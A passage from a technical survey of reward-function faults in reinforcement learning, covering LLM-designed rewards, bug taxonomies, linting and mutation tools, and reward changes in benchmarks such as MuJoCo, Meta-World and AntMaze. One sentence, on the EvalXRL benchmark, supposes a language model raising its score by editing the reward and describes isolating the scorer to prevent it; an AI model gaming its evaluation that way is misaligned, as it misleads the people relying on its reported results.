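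The study also compared ways of revising a reward after a short training run. The table gives the average success rate of the final agents on two tasks with keys and doors.

| Reward | DoorKey 8 × 8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |
| Model, single attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Model, revised from training results alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
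| Model, revised from results and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Model, as above, with automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Revising a reward function from training results alone is similar to the trial and error human designers use, and on KeyCorridor it did no better than adding no shaping. A list of typical mistakes improved results substantially on that task. The automatic warnings gave a smaller gain that could be due to chance, because success rates varied greatly between runs.

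When the model received full documentation and the list of mistakes before its first attempt, its single attempts improved to 79% on DoorKey and 52% on KeyCorridor. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, reached 91% and 84% under the same conditions. Later revision gave no statistically reliable benefit in any of the six combinations of model and task. This suggests that much of the improvement came from knowing what to avoid. Such a list might help human designers too, although nobody in these studies gave people one.

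One automatic warning appears when an agent earns a high return but seldom succeeds. It caught rewards like the one for walking forward, but it gave false alarms on simulated running. The program had no definition of success for that task and recorded every attempt as a failure. The warning appeared after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* judged rewards by how well trained agents performed and did not calculate the best policy for each one. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the reward described the wrong task or that PPO, the only algorithm in the study, failed to learn from a correct reward. The gridworld researchers could tell these cases apart by using value iteration, but that requires an environment small enough to solve exactly.

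## Reward faults in bug reports from deep reinforcement learning programs

Programmers whose agents fail to learn often ask for help online, and sometimes a reply identifies the fault in their code. Two groups of software researchers collected such exchanges to find out which mistakes people make in deep reinforcement learning, where the agent relies on neural networks. The first group, in 2021, listed no faults in the definition of a reward function, while the second, in 2024, placed nearly a third of its faults in a category for rewards. The groups probably differed so much largely because they had different rules for what counts as a fault.

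### How researchers build a fault taxonomy

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) presents a fault taxonomy, which classifies mistakes found in real programs. The faults came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where software projects keep their code and a public list of reported problems, called issues.

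The researchers searched Stack Overflow for questions about reinforcement learning in general and about four programming frameworks: OpenAI Gym, Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce. They found 2,072 questions and kept the 329 whose askers had accepted an answer. They added 432 closed issues from the four frameworks' GitHub projects, for a total of 761 items.

Two researchers read every item and gave each fault a short descriptive label. The others then commented and proposed new labels. The team grouped similar labels into types and settled disagreements in a meeting. They discarded items that did not involve fixing a bug, bugs in the frameworks themselves, ordinary programming errors and faults with an unclear cause. They found 47 bugs, about 86% of them from Stack Overflow, and ended with 27 faults of 11 types.

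Labelling takes judgement, so researchers often measure how well the labellers agree before they discuss their choices. Nikanjam and colleagues give no such measure. The second group did measure agreement. Its members built μPRL, a tool for testing reinforcement learning programs, and based it on their own taxonomy. They started with 1,120 items from GitHub and 1,667 from Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. They assigned each Stack Exchange post to two labellers at random and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

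α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. For example, if the pairs disagreed on 40% of posts and would have disagreed on 88% had the same labels been matched at random, alpha would be 1 − 0.40/0.88, or about 0.55. Krippendorff advises relying on values above 0.8 and rejecting data when the confidence interval falls below 0.667.

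The μPRL labellers' agreement score was 0.546 before discussion and 0.926 afterwards. Each pair met to resolve its differences, so the second score mainly shows that the discussions ended in agreement. The first score better indicates whether another team would choose the same labels. It is low even though the labellers could pick from a shared list that included the labels of the first taxonomy.

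Researchers can also ask practitioners whether a taxonomy matches their experience. Nikanjam and colleagues emailed a survey to 210 people who had contributed to reinforcement learning projects or written accepted answers, and 19 replied. Each of the 11 types was familiar to at least 37% of them. This kind of survey works well for confirming the types already listed, but it can reveal a missing type only if a respondent describes it in a comment.

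### Eleven fault types and no reward functions

The 11 types fall into four categories:

| Category | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Interacting with the environment | Never advancing the environment a step; missing the end of an episode; failing to reset or close the environment |
| Exploring | No exploration; a poor exploration rate |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule; poor update frequency; wrong network update; wrong gradients |
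| Output layer | Wrong output; wrong activation function |

None of these faults concerns the definition of the reward. Missing the end of an episode comes closest, because termination is part of the problem specification. A missing reset can also corrupt rewards, as in the earlier driving example. But both faults are in the code that uses the environment, and the reward function itself could be sensible.

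A typical entry involves CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent's return was low and stopped improving because it always took the action its network rated highest and never tried anything else, not because of a fault in the reward function. The accepted answer had the agent act at random with probability 2^(−episode/30), which is 50% in episode 30 and about 10% in episode 100.

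When asked what the taxonomy had missed, three of the 19 survey participants mentioned how people define the problem, including its evaluation metrics and reward function. One wrote of "Problems related to defining reward systems for new environments for efficient learning." Nikanjam and colleagues replied that such problems are "not directly related to faults in DRL programs" and left the taxonomy unchanged.

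That boundary is defensible for a study of programming errors, because a program can correctly implement a reward that its author should never have chosen. But it also means that the absence of reward faults from the list is no evidence of how often people write bad rewards.

### What DRLinter can see

Nikanjam and colleagues also built DRLinter, a static checker, which examines a program without running it. It works on programs written with Gym and the TensorFlow library that use DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table.

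DRLinter converts the code into a graph. The nodes stand for parts such as the environment, each step, the network and the exploration method, and the edges show how these parts connect. It then applies a rule for each type of fault it covers. The rule for a missing step, for instance, matches any program that creates an environment but has no step node after it. When a rule matches, DRLinter attaches a fault code to the graph, and at the end it turns these codes into a report. Checking a program takes about 1.7 seconds.

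The researchers tested DRLinter on 21 faulty programs. They made 15 of these by inserting faults into a working CartPole program, and DRLinter found every fault. The other six came from real bug reports. In those six, DRLinter found 75% of the known faults (its recall), which may well be six out of eight, and all its warnings were correct (100% precision). It missed an unsuitable activation function, for example, because the graph leaves out the details of the neural network. All six programs contained a fault, so the test does not show how often DRLinter would raise a false alarm on a correct program.

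DRLinter could detect that a program never requests a reward from its environment, but it cannot evaluate how the reward is calculated, which its graph does not represent. Such a check would be hard to add. DRLinter's existing rules apply to practically any DQN program, since all of them must step the environment and nearly all must explore. There is no comparable rule for whether a car should lose 100 points for overlapping the oncoming lane, because that depends on the task and on the other terms in the reward.

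### The reward category in the μPRL taxonomy

The μPRL researchers treated a poorly designed reward as a fault. The counts in their figure add up to 112 instances, with 35 in the reward category, more than in any other category.

| Reward fault | Stack Exchange | GitHub | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal reward function | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Sparse reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward not defined for the whole range of behaviour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
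| Potential of the final step not set to zero | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Missing normalisation or scaling | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Unnecessary normalisation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward wrapper applied after observations are normalised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suboptimal discount factor | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **Total** | **18** | **17** | **35** |

The largest category, the suboptimal reward function, is also the vaguest. The researchers illustrate it with four-legged robots, whose rewards encourage speed but penalise vibration and energy use, with weights that programmers have to set by hand. The label could refer to a badly chosen weight, a missing term or a bonus that an agent can collect forever. The driving audit needed several checks to tell such problems apart, so these 15 instances are weak evidence of which design flaws are common.

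A sparse reward is one the agent seldom receives, perhaps only at the end of an episode. Such a reward may describe the task perfectly and still be hard to learn from, so whether it counts as a fault depends on the learning algorithm. The usual repair is shaping, which the driving auditors treated as a likely source of problems. A sparse reward function could therefore pass their audit and be classified as a bug in this taxonomy.

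If a programmer overlooks some trajectories the agent might take, the reward function does not cover them. For example, a parking reward might give points for being within a metre of the space and subtract points beyond five metres, with no rule for the distances between. If the code returns zero between one and five metres, the program runs normally but the agent gets no guidance there.

Normalisation rescales numbers to a convenient range. The scale can strongly affect a network, as it did for the gridworld participant whose scaled-up reward failed with DDQN. Clipping is riskier than scaling because it can give different outcomes the same reward. The taxonomy lists both missing and unnecessary normalisation as faults, which suggests that whether to normalise also depends on the algorithm.

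The wrapper fault occurs when wrappers that work as intended on their own are applied in the wrong order. Suppose one wrapper reads a car's speed from the observation and subtracts a point from the reward when the speed is above 30 metres per second. If another wrapper has already rescaled the speed to lie between −1 and 1, the penalty is never applied.

The discount factor accounts for seven instances, six of them from Stack Exchange. In these reports, the agent may have had the wrong task or may have learned the right task badly, and the count combines both kinds of fault.

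### A final potential that is not zero

The most clearly defined fault in the reward category occurs in potential-based shaping, when the program does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

Suppose a legged robot has to cross ten metres of ice. It gets 10 points for reaching the other side, loses 5 for falling and gets nothing for staying where it is. The programmer adds shaping with the number of metres covered as the potential, so each metre forward is worth a point. For simplicity, assume rewards are not discounted and every failed attempt ends in a fall at eight metres.

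| Outcome | No shaping | Shaping with the fault | Shaping with a final potential of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the other side | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Falls at eight metres | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without shaping, trying and staying put have the same expected reward when the robot succeeds one third of the time, since 10 × 1/3 − 5 × 2/3 = 0. A robot that succeeds less often should stay put. With the fault, even a robot that always falls gets 3 points for trying, because it keeps eight points for the distance it covered and loses only five for falling. Setting off is therefore always better than staying. Setting the final potential to zero takes the eight points back on the last step.

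In Python the repair is a single condition:

```python
phi_next = 0.0 if terminated else potential(next_state)
shaping = gamma * phi_next - potential(state)
```

A program with the fault calls `potential(next_state)` in every case. It runs without an error, and the robot learns to walk. Someone watching the robot fall over and over would probably conclude that it needed more training.

The correct version of the shaping can also look wrong. If the programmer uses minus the remaining distance as the potential, a robot that falls two metres from the far side receives 0 − (−2) = 2 points of shaping when it falls. Someone reading the printed rewards could mistake this for a bonus for falling. But the shaping over a whole episode adds up to 0 − (−10) = 10 points no matter how the episode ends, so it cannot make one ending better than another.

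The μPRL researchers found only two reports of this fault, both on GitHub. The fault can occur only in programs that use potential-based shaping, and the taxonomy does not include a count of those programs. Two reports could therefore mean that the mistake is rare, or that it is common but few programs use the method.

### Putting reward faults in on purpose

Mutation testing evaluates tests by inserting small faults into a working program and counting how many of the altered programs, called mutants, the tests catch. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, and *DRLMutation* (Li, Zheng and colleagues) presents another framework for the same purpose.

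μPRL proposes 15 mutation operators based on its taxonomy of faults, each of which inserts one kind of fault into a program. Three concern the reward: changing the discount factor, making the reward sparse and changing its scale. μPRL implements eight of the 15, but only the discount factor operator from the reward group. The other two would need separate code for each environment, because every environment calculates its reward differently. The suboptimal reward function, the most frequent fault in the whole taxonomy, has no operator of its own. An automatic tool can change the discount factor, `gamma`, in any program, but inserting a plausible design mistake requires information about what the reward is for.

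Reward faults also make mutants harder to judge. Testers often compare the returns of the original and altered programs, but a reward fault changes how the return is calculated. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme example from Pendulum, a simulated task in which the best possible return is 0. They replaced every reward with zero before it reached the learning algorithm. The training log then showed a perfect return of 0, while the trained agents scored between −1,639 and −1,196 under the real reward. Testers therefore need the original reward or a separate task metric to judge a reward mutant.

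*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different use for inserted faults. Explanation methods for reinforcement learning can show which parts of an image affected an agent's action, or how much each reward term contributed to its choice. The proposed benchmark, EvalXRL, would give a language model a broken agent and one such method, ask it to repair the agent, and measure how well the repaired agent performs. If the broken agent scored 20, a healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair would score (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75. The scoring program runs in a separate container with its own copy of the environment, so the model cannot raise its score by editing the reward. For comparison, other runs would give the model no explanation method or a plain description of the fault.

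Several of the planned faults concern the reward in Treasure Grid, a 6 × 6 gridworld with large treasures worth 10, small ones worth 1 and pits worth −5:

- Clipping removes the difference between large and small treasures.
- A value error reduces the large treasure from 10 to 1.5.
- A badly designed step penalty makes it worthwhile to hover near small treasures.
- A discount factor of 0.3 replaces the correct 0.99.

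The last fault has a large effect even on such a small grid. Suppose the agent can take only one treasure, and the large one is two steps further away than the small one. With a discount factor of 0.3, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, compared with 1 for the small one, so the agent takes the small one. At 0.99, the agent would prefer the small treasure only if the large one were at least about 230 steps further away. The value error is less certain to matter. At 0.99, a single treasure worth 1.5 is still the better choice unless it is about 40 steps further away, which is impossible on an open 6 × 6 grid. The error's effect therefore depends on rules such as whether an agent can collect from the same square repeatedly.

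EvalXRL has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues designed its faults by hand, drawing on the earlier taxonomies, and acknowledge that success on them may not carry over to faults in deployed systems. They suggest sampling from real bug reports instead, but add that those bugs are often hard to separate from the details of their projects.

### Faults that never become reports

A reward fault enters a taxonomy only if somebody notices it, reports it publicly and describes it in a form the researchers keep. Each condition excludes some kinds of fault more than others.

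Nikanjam and colleagues kept only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, which removed 84% of those they had found. They examined a sample of 207 rejected questions and classified 27% as questions about implementation, such as how to apply reinforcement learning to a particular problem, which have no single right answer. Questions about how to reward an agent are often of this kind, while a question about a missing function call is much more likely to get a definitive answer. The μPRL researchers didn't depend on accepted answers in the same way, but they kept only Stack Exchange posts that contained code, which excluded posts that described a reward only in words or as a formula.

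Excluding ordinary programming errors can also leave out serious reward faults. If someone adds a collision penalty instead of subtracting it, the agent learns to seek out collisions. Few mistakes in a reward function could do more harm, but a strict labeller might discard this one because sign errors occur in every kind of program. Excluding framework bugs leaves out faults that can make an agent train on the wrong rewards even when the user's reward function is correct. Gou and Lu list cases that others had reported in libraries for training several agents together. In one, the Tianshou library dropped the rewards an agent earned while its opponent was moving. In another, the RLlib library gave an agent a reward of 0 instead of the environment's reward if the agent had no final observation.

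The largest loss probably comes from faults that nobody notices. Gou and Lu tested how visible faults are by altering the observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passed between an environment and the program training the agent. They replaced values with zero, the value from the previous step or a less precise number. On four simulated control tasks, they altered a single value in some runs, a small share in others and every possible value in the rest. They then applied two common checks to the learning curves to see whether the return had risen by a set amount and whether the final return was unusual compared with ten runs without a fault.

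When only some values were wrong, the first check caught at most 10% of faulty runs and the second at most 21%. They missed the rest because of chance differences between training runs. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, altering one value changed the final return by a median of 197 points, while the standard deviation between normal runs was 259. The researchers could catch every fault by recording each step on both sides and comparing the records. This added a median of 3% to training time on Pendulum.

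Most of these faults did little damage to the finished agent. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below normal ones. But Gou and Lu studied rewards that changed on their way to the learning algorithm. Comparing records cannot detect a reward that was wrong from the start, because the environment and the algorithm would both record the same wrong number.

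An audit of one research project found faults of this second kind. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, examined a program that trains agents to assign electric cars to charging stations in simulations of Rabat and Tangier. They found five defects, none of which had stopped the program or produced results that looked wrong. Three affected the reward:

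- The program limited rewards to between −2 and 1 in all versions of an experiment, although the limit belonged to a correction that one version was supposed to lack. The comparison was therefore not between the old and new rewards.
- The program charged a penalty at every time step when it should have charged it once per event. A related counter of rejected vehicles was too high by a factor of as much as 125.
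- The program scaled a distance to between 0 and 1 for the neural network, then passed the scaled value to a reward function that divided it by 10,000 again.

If the first scaling also used 10,000 metres, a five-kilometre detour should have reduced the reward by 0.5 points but reduced it by only 0.00005. The detour penalty was almost zero for the two agents with neural networks. A third agent, which used a table, received the distance in metres and kept the full penalty, so the researchers were comparing algorithms trained on different rewards. This fault resembles the wrapper fault that appears only once in the μPRL taxonomy, and nobody could have found it by reading the formula.

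Moumni and colleagues used a stricter standard of proof than either taxonomy. They counted a defect only after stating what the code should do, tracing the violation to particular lines, reproducing it and adding a test to stop it from returning. They also wrote an eight-item checklist for similar projects. When they later regenerated their results, three of the checks caught two new defects, but three more defects fell outside the checklist. They audited only their own project and say they cannot estimate how often these defects occur elsewhere.

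## Benchmark rewards that changed between versions

Researchers usually test a new learning algorithm on a benchmark, a set of ready-made environments that many groups share, and compare their scores with published ones. The scores are comparable only if everyone used the same reward function. Several popular benchmarks changed their reward functions between versions, but the environments kept their names or changed only a digit at the end.

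The longest record of such changes belongs to a group of robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They appeared in 2016 in OpenAI's Gym, a library of environments, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in its successor, Gymnasium. According to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers have used them. Each environment name ends in a version number, as in Ant-v4. Versions 2 and 3 date from 2018, version 4 from about 2022 and version 5 from October 2024.

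| Environment | Task | Reward before v5 | Reward in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Four-legged robot runs forward | Contact cost zero with some simulator versions, then off by default; survival bonus even on the step of a fall | Contact cost always on; no bonus on the step of a fall |
| Humanoid | Two-legged robot walks forward | Contact cost zero; same bonus | Both corrected |
| Hopper, Walker2d | One- and two-legged robots move forward | Same bonus | Corrected |
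| Inverted pendulums | Cart balances one or two poles | Same bonus | Corrected |
| Pusher | Arm pushes an object to a goal | Distances measured before the simulation step | Distances measured after it |

### Contact costs that vanished

The Farama Foundation's *Ant* page gives the reward for one step as

r = healthy bonus + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖²

The healthy bonus is 1, v is the forward speed in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the eight motor torques, each between −1 and 1. The last term, the contact cost, is the sum of the squares of the forces on the robot's body parts, with each force clipped to between −1 and 1 before squaring.

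In the GitHub thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a user pointed out that the contact forces, which made up 84 of the 111 numbers the agent observed, were always zero. With MuJoCo 2.0, the program read every contact force as zero, so the contact cost was also zero in both Ant and Humanoid. Users with an older version of the simulator still had the full reward, so two people could correctly report using Ant-v2 but have trained on different rewards.

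Version 4 left the contact cost out of Ant by default. In a discussion from December 2022, mirrored on Lightrun, one maintainer conceded that the team had not considered how this would affect the return over a long episode. Another proposed adding a note to the documentation to avoid needing a version 5. The team later released version 5 and put the cost back.

### One episode under two versions

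With default settings, the two latest versions of the Ant reward are:

- v4: r = 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖²
- v5: r = (1 if healthy, otherwise 0) + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖²

The ant counts as healthy while its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground, and by default the episode ends when it leaves that range. Suppose the ant stays healthy for three steps and falls on the fourth. The penalty for its torques is 0.4 per step, and the squared contact forces add up to 20 on each of the first three steps and 40 on the fourth.

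| Step | Speed (m/s) | v4 reward | v5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.10 | 2.09 |
| 4 (falls) | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| **Return** | | **5.90** | **4.85** |

The bonus on the last step accounts for 1 point of the difference, and contact costs account for 0.05. Version 5 counts 78 force readings, so the contact cost cannot exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step, or 39 points over a full episode of 1,000 steps. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a faster reimplementation, lists 6,000 as Ant's reward threshold, the return at which the benchmark counts the task as solved. That maximum contact cost is less than 1% of the threshold.

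The change to what the agent observes may matter more. Version 4 gives the agent 27 numbers by default, and version 5 adds the 78 force readings. If an algorithm scores differently on the two versions, the cause could be the reward, the longer observation or both. The announcement of version 5 gives no figures for the effects on performance and refers readers to GitHub. One user in the thread on zero forces worried that an algorithm might beat another under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose to it under 1.5. No published study appears to have tested this.

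### A bonus for falling over

Giving the survival bonus on the step of a fall adds only one point per episode, but it might still matter. The clearest example is the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, where the bonus is the whole reward. Before version 5, the agent received 1 point on every step, including the one on which the pole fell. The reward was therefore constant, and the agent could learn only from the points stopping after a fall.

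An algorithm that handles termination correctly can learn to balance the pole under either reward. With γ = 0.99, balancing it indefinitely gives a discounted return of 100, while letting it fall on the next step gives 1 under the old reward and 0 under the new one, so the best policy is the same. But an untrained agent's value estimates are usually near zero, so under the old reward, a step that ends in a fall initially looks as good as any other. Under the new reward it looks worse from the start, which probably explains why the Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the fix.

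A mistake in the user's program can also do more harm under the old reward. If the program treats a fall as a time limit and adds an estimate of future reward, every state is worth 100 whatever the agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn.

The version with two poles gives a reward of 10 per step minus small penalties. According to the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Double Pendulum*, one penalty is the squared difference between the height of the upper pole's tip and 2 metres. The same page gives the tip's maximum height as 1.2 metres, so the agent loses at least 0.64 per step however well it balances, and the highest possible return is about 9,360 instead of 10,000. This is harmless because every policy that keeps the poles upright loses nearly the same amount, but a reader may not realise that a score of 9,350 is nearly perfect.

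CartPole still gives 1 point on every step by default, including the last. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* record a new option in 2024, `sutton_barto_reward`, that removes the point for the step on which the pole falls. Users must turn it on, so old and new scores remain comparable. The time limit, however, rose from 200 steps in CartPole-v0 to 500 in v1, according to a CSDN repost of the official documentation, so a score of 200 is perfect in v0 but mediocre in v1.

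### Distances measured one step late

Pusher penalises the distance between the object and its goal, and the distance between the arm's fingertip and the object. Through version 4, the program measured both distances before the simulator carried out the agent's action. In version 5, it measures them afterwards, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pusher* page.

If d₀ is the starting distance and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances after each action, then over three steps the old reward subtracts d₀ + d₁ + d₂ and the new one subtracts d₁ + d₂ + d₃. For example, if the object starts 0.5 metres from the goal and moves 0.1 metres closer with each action, the old distance penalty is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 and the new one is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. For an episode of any length, the two penalties differ only by the first distance minus the last.

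The change hardly affects which policy is best. No action can alter the initial distance d₀, and each later distance now counts one step earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99, this makes distance weigh about 1% more relative to the penalty for large torques. Learning could still be easier because the reward for an action now reflects what that action did, but nobody seems to have measured how much easier.

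An auditor should not rely on the page's formula alone, because it conflicts with the text. The text describes the second term as the fingertip's distance from the object, but the formula subtracts the goal's position. As printed, the formula would reward the arm for reaching for the goal and leaving the object behind.

### What standing still is worth

The walking and running robots also get a survival bonus for every step they stay up, though staying up is not their task. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives the reward as 1 point per step plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for effort. A step lasts 0.008 seconds and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode earns 1,000 points, 26% of the threshold of 3,800.

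A Hopper that moves at two metres per second and falls after 300 steps covers 4.8 metres and earns 300 × (1 + 2) = 900 points, less than the 1,000 it would earn by standing still. A learning curve that levels off at 1,000 could come from either a robot that hops and falls or one that has learned to stand. Version 5 reports the terms of Hopper's reward separately, so researchers can now tell the two apart without watching a video.

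An agent has an even stronger reason to do nothing in Ant. If it chooses torques at random, as an untrained agent roughly does, their squares add up to 8/3 on average, and the penalty for effort is 1.33 points per step. The bonus offsets only 1 point of this, so moving at random loses about a third of a point per step, while keeping the motors off and staying upright earns a full point. An ant that stays still, low enough to count as healthy, can collect 1,000 points, a sixth of the threshold.

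Without the survival bonus, an untrained ant would lose points on nearly every step, and because a fall ends the episode, it would do best to fall at once. The bonus removes that incentive but creates a weaker one to stand still. Walker2d has the same bonus of 1 per step, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. By the driving audit's standard, the bonus is shaping, since it rewards staying up as a means of moving forward. It is also unsafe shaping in principle, although trained agents generally do learn to run, because running eventually earns several times as much reward as standing.

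### Two sets of rewards in Meta-World

The MuJoCo changes were small, and the maintainers documented most of them. A larger change occurred in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Researchers use it to train one agent on many tasks at once, and they compare agents by success rate. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the original rewards (V1) had been entirely replaced with a new set (V2) under the same benchmark name, and that later papers had compared results across the two.

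The V1 reward was written for one task, moving an object to a goal, and adapted to the others by deleting steps. It prescribed a sequence of movements and depended on whether the gripper had already closed, so the same position could earn different rewards depending on what came before. On some tasks, even an agent that maximised the reward would seldom succeed. The V2 rewards were written mostly separately for each task and did not depend on earlier events. The designers used trial and error with a single algorithm, PPO, adding terms to each task's reward until PPO could learn the task. PPO reached about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

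The scale of the rewards changed most. When the arm succeeds at picking up and placing an object, V1 gives up to about 1,200 points per step and V2 gives 10. The current text of *Meta-World* (2019) does not mention this change and describes rewards between 0 and 10 for every task, which fits V2. McLean and colleagues cite a 2021 revision of the paper for V2, so the text probably changed along with the code.

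Three methods for sharing a neural network between tasks were trained on both the V1 and V2 rewards, with ten runs each. The "published" rows show the success rates compared in a 2024 paper, which took Soft Modularization's result from V1 and the other two methods' results from V2.

| Success rate (%) | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
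| 10 tasks, V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| 10 tasks, V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 tasks, published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| 50 tasks, V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| 50 tasks, V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

Soft Modularization ranks last by nearly 14 points in the published figures for ten tasks. When all three methods train on the same rewards, it ranks first under both V1 and V2. Its 1.7-point lead over MOORE under V2 could be chance, but the large deficit is gone. This is the clearest measured case of a reward change distorting a ranking. The distortion came from mixing the versions, since the methods rank in the same order when either version is used throughout.

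The result for 50 tasks is less certain. An appendix to the same paper lists MOORE's V2 score as 72.0 instead of 65.3 for what appears to be the same experiment, and the higher score would put MOORE clearly ahead. PaCo's published score of 85.4 is also doubtful because PaCo's own paper had reported 71.6, a discrepancy unrelated to the reward.

McLean and colleagues attribute the poorer results under V1 to differences in reward scale between tasks. All three methods train one network to estimate returns for every task, and such networks usually learn by reducing squared errors. If one task's rewards are 100 times larger than another's, the same percentage error in its estimated return can add up to 10,000 times as much to the training loss, so the task with small rewards has little influence on what the network learns. Methods that estimate returns differently were less sensitive to reward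 scale. MAML, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with both sets of rewards.

Some earlier results may now be impossible to check. The team obtained 70.5% on ten tasks with a method called PCGrad, compared with the 90% reported in the PCGrad paper. The team suspects the higher figure came from an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

### The same robot in another suite

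A benchmark can also keep its name when a different group rebuilds it. DeepMind's Control Suite has its own Hopper, with an extra joint, a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and episodes that continue after the robot falls. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, ran the same algorithms on both Hoppers, with 30 runs each.

On Gym's Hopper, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, matched or beat SAC. On DeepMind's Hopper they earned no reward, while SAC made some progress. To test whether ending episodes after a fall explained the difference, the researchers let episodes on Gym's Hopper continue. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM did about as well as before, so most of the gap must come from the reward, the extra joint or both. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and it compares two designs rather than two versions of one. It does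 show that a ranking on one "Hopper" may not hold on another environment of that name.

### A reward that was always zero

AntMaze places the Ant robot in a maze and rewards it for reaching a goal. It is best known from D4RL, a collection of recorded trajectories for training agents offline, without further interaction with the environment. The Farama Foundation rebuilt these environments in its robotics library, but the settings do not exactly match the originals.

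In one mode, the program sets a new goal each time the ant reaches the old one. The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for the library show that, until September 2023, the program moved the goal before calculating the reward. An ant that had just reached its goal was therefore far from the new one, and the reward was always zero. Every policy had the same return, so no learning algorithm could have made progress in this mode.

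The maintainers fixed the order of the two operations and released the corrected version as AntMaze-v4. The fix does not change existing offline datasets, which store the reward recorded at each step. The same release lets users recalculate those rewards in bulk, but users have to know that the stored rewards need recalculating. There seems to be no count of the datasets or results affected.

### Fixing a reward and keeping results comparable

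Gymnasium's maintainers now usually raise an environment's version number when they change how it behaves. They moved Lunar Lander from v2 to v3 when they corrected its random wind, and CarRacing to v3 when they began counting a finished track as termination instead of a time limit. In April 2026 they moved Taxi to v4 because its rainy-weather option had not worked as documented.

An environment's version number doesn't cover everything that determines the reward. The release that updated Taxi also corrected a wrapper that rescales rewards for copies of an environment run in parallel, which had behaved differently from the wrapper for single environments. Someone who trains with this wrapper on the same version of Hopper before and after that release can therefore get different rewards. To reproduce an agent's rewards exactly, a reader needs the versions of the environment, library and simulator,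 and a list of the wrappers.

In Pusher, the object that the arm pushes had a lower density than air, which caused no visible trouble until MuJoCo 3 changed how the simulation behaved. Version 5 was already in a trial release when one maintainer asked on GitHub whether to correct the density before the final release. Another objected that people might already be using version 5 for research, and suggested leaving the fix for a version 6. The final version 5 has a heavier object, so the name Pusher-v5 seems to have referred to different environments in the trial release of February 2024 and from May onwards.

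The objection was still reasonable. Researchers judge a score against earlier scores, so a small flaw that affects every algorithm equally may do less harm than a correction that makes new results incomparable with old ones. The argument is strongest for CartPole's constant reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. It is weak for AntMaze, where scores earned under the faulty reward are not worth preserving. It also assumes that the flaw affects all algorithms equally, which was not true of Meta-World's V1 reward. When that reward changed, PaCo gained 47 points on ten tasks and Soft Modularization gained 13.

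Maintainers can avoid the choice by keeping the old reward under its old name and adding the corrected one under a new name. McLean and colleagues did this for Meta-World, where users can now select V1 or V2 rewards. They decided against writing a third set, although their code confusingly labels its tasks `reach-v3` and so on. Old versions can become hard to maintain, however. Gymnasium's v2 and v3 robot environments depended on an unmaintained library that prevented an upgrade to a newer version of Python. In June 2025 the maintainers moved these environments to the separate robotics library, which people must now install to reproduce old results.

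McLean and colleagues recommend that researchers run competing methods themselves instead of copying scores from earlier papers. If everyone did this, maintainers could fix rewards freely, because each paper would compare all its methods on the same version. But one training run on all 50 Meta-World tasks took them about 25 hours on a data-centre GPU. Ten runs of each of five methods would take about 1,250 hours. Many groups will therefore probably keep copying scores, and maintainers will have reason to leave some known bugs unfixed.

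## What papers leave out about their rewards

To reproduce an agent's rewards, a reader needs more than the right version of the environment. Only one of the ten focus papers in the driving audit, the CIRL paper, gave its full problem specification. In their appendix, Knox and colleagues mark every detail of the other nine that came wholly or partly from correspondence, which shows where the gaps were:

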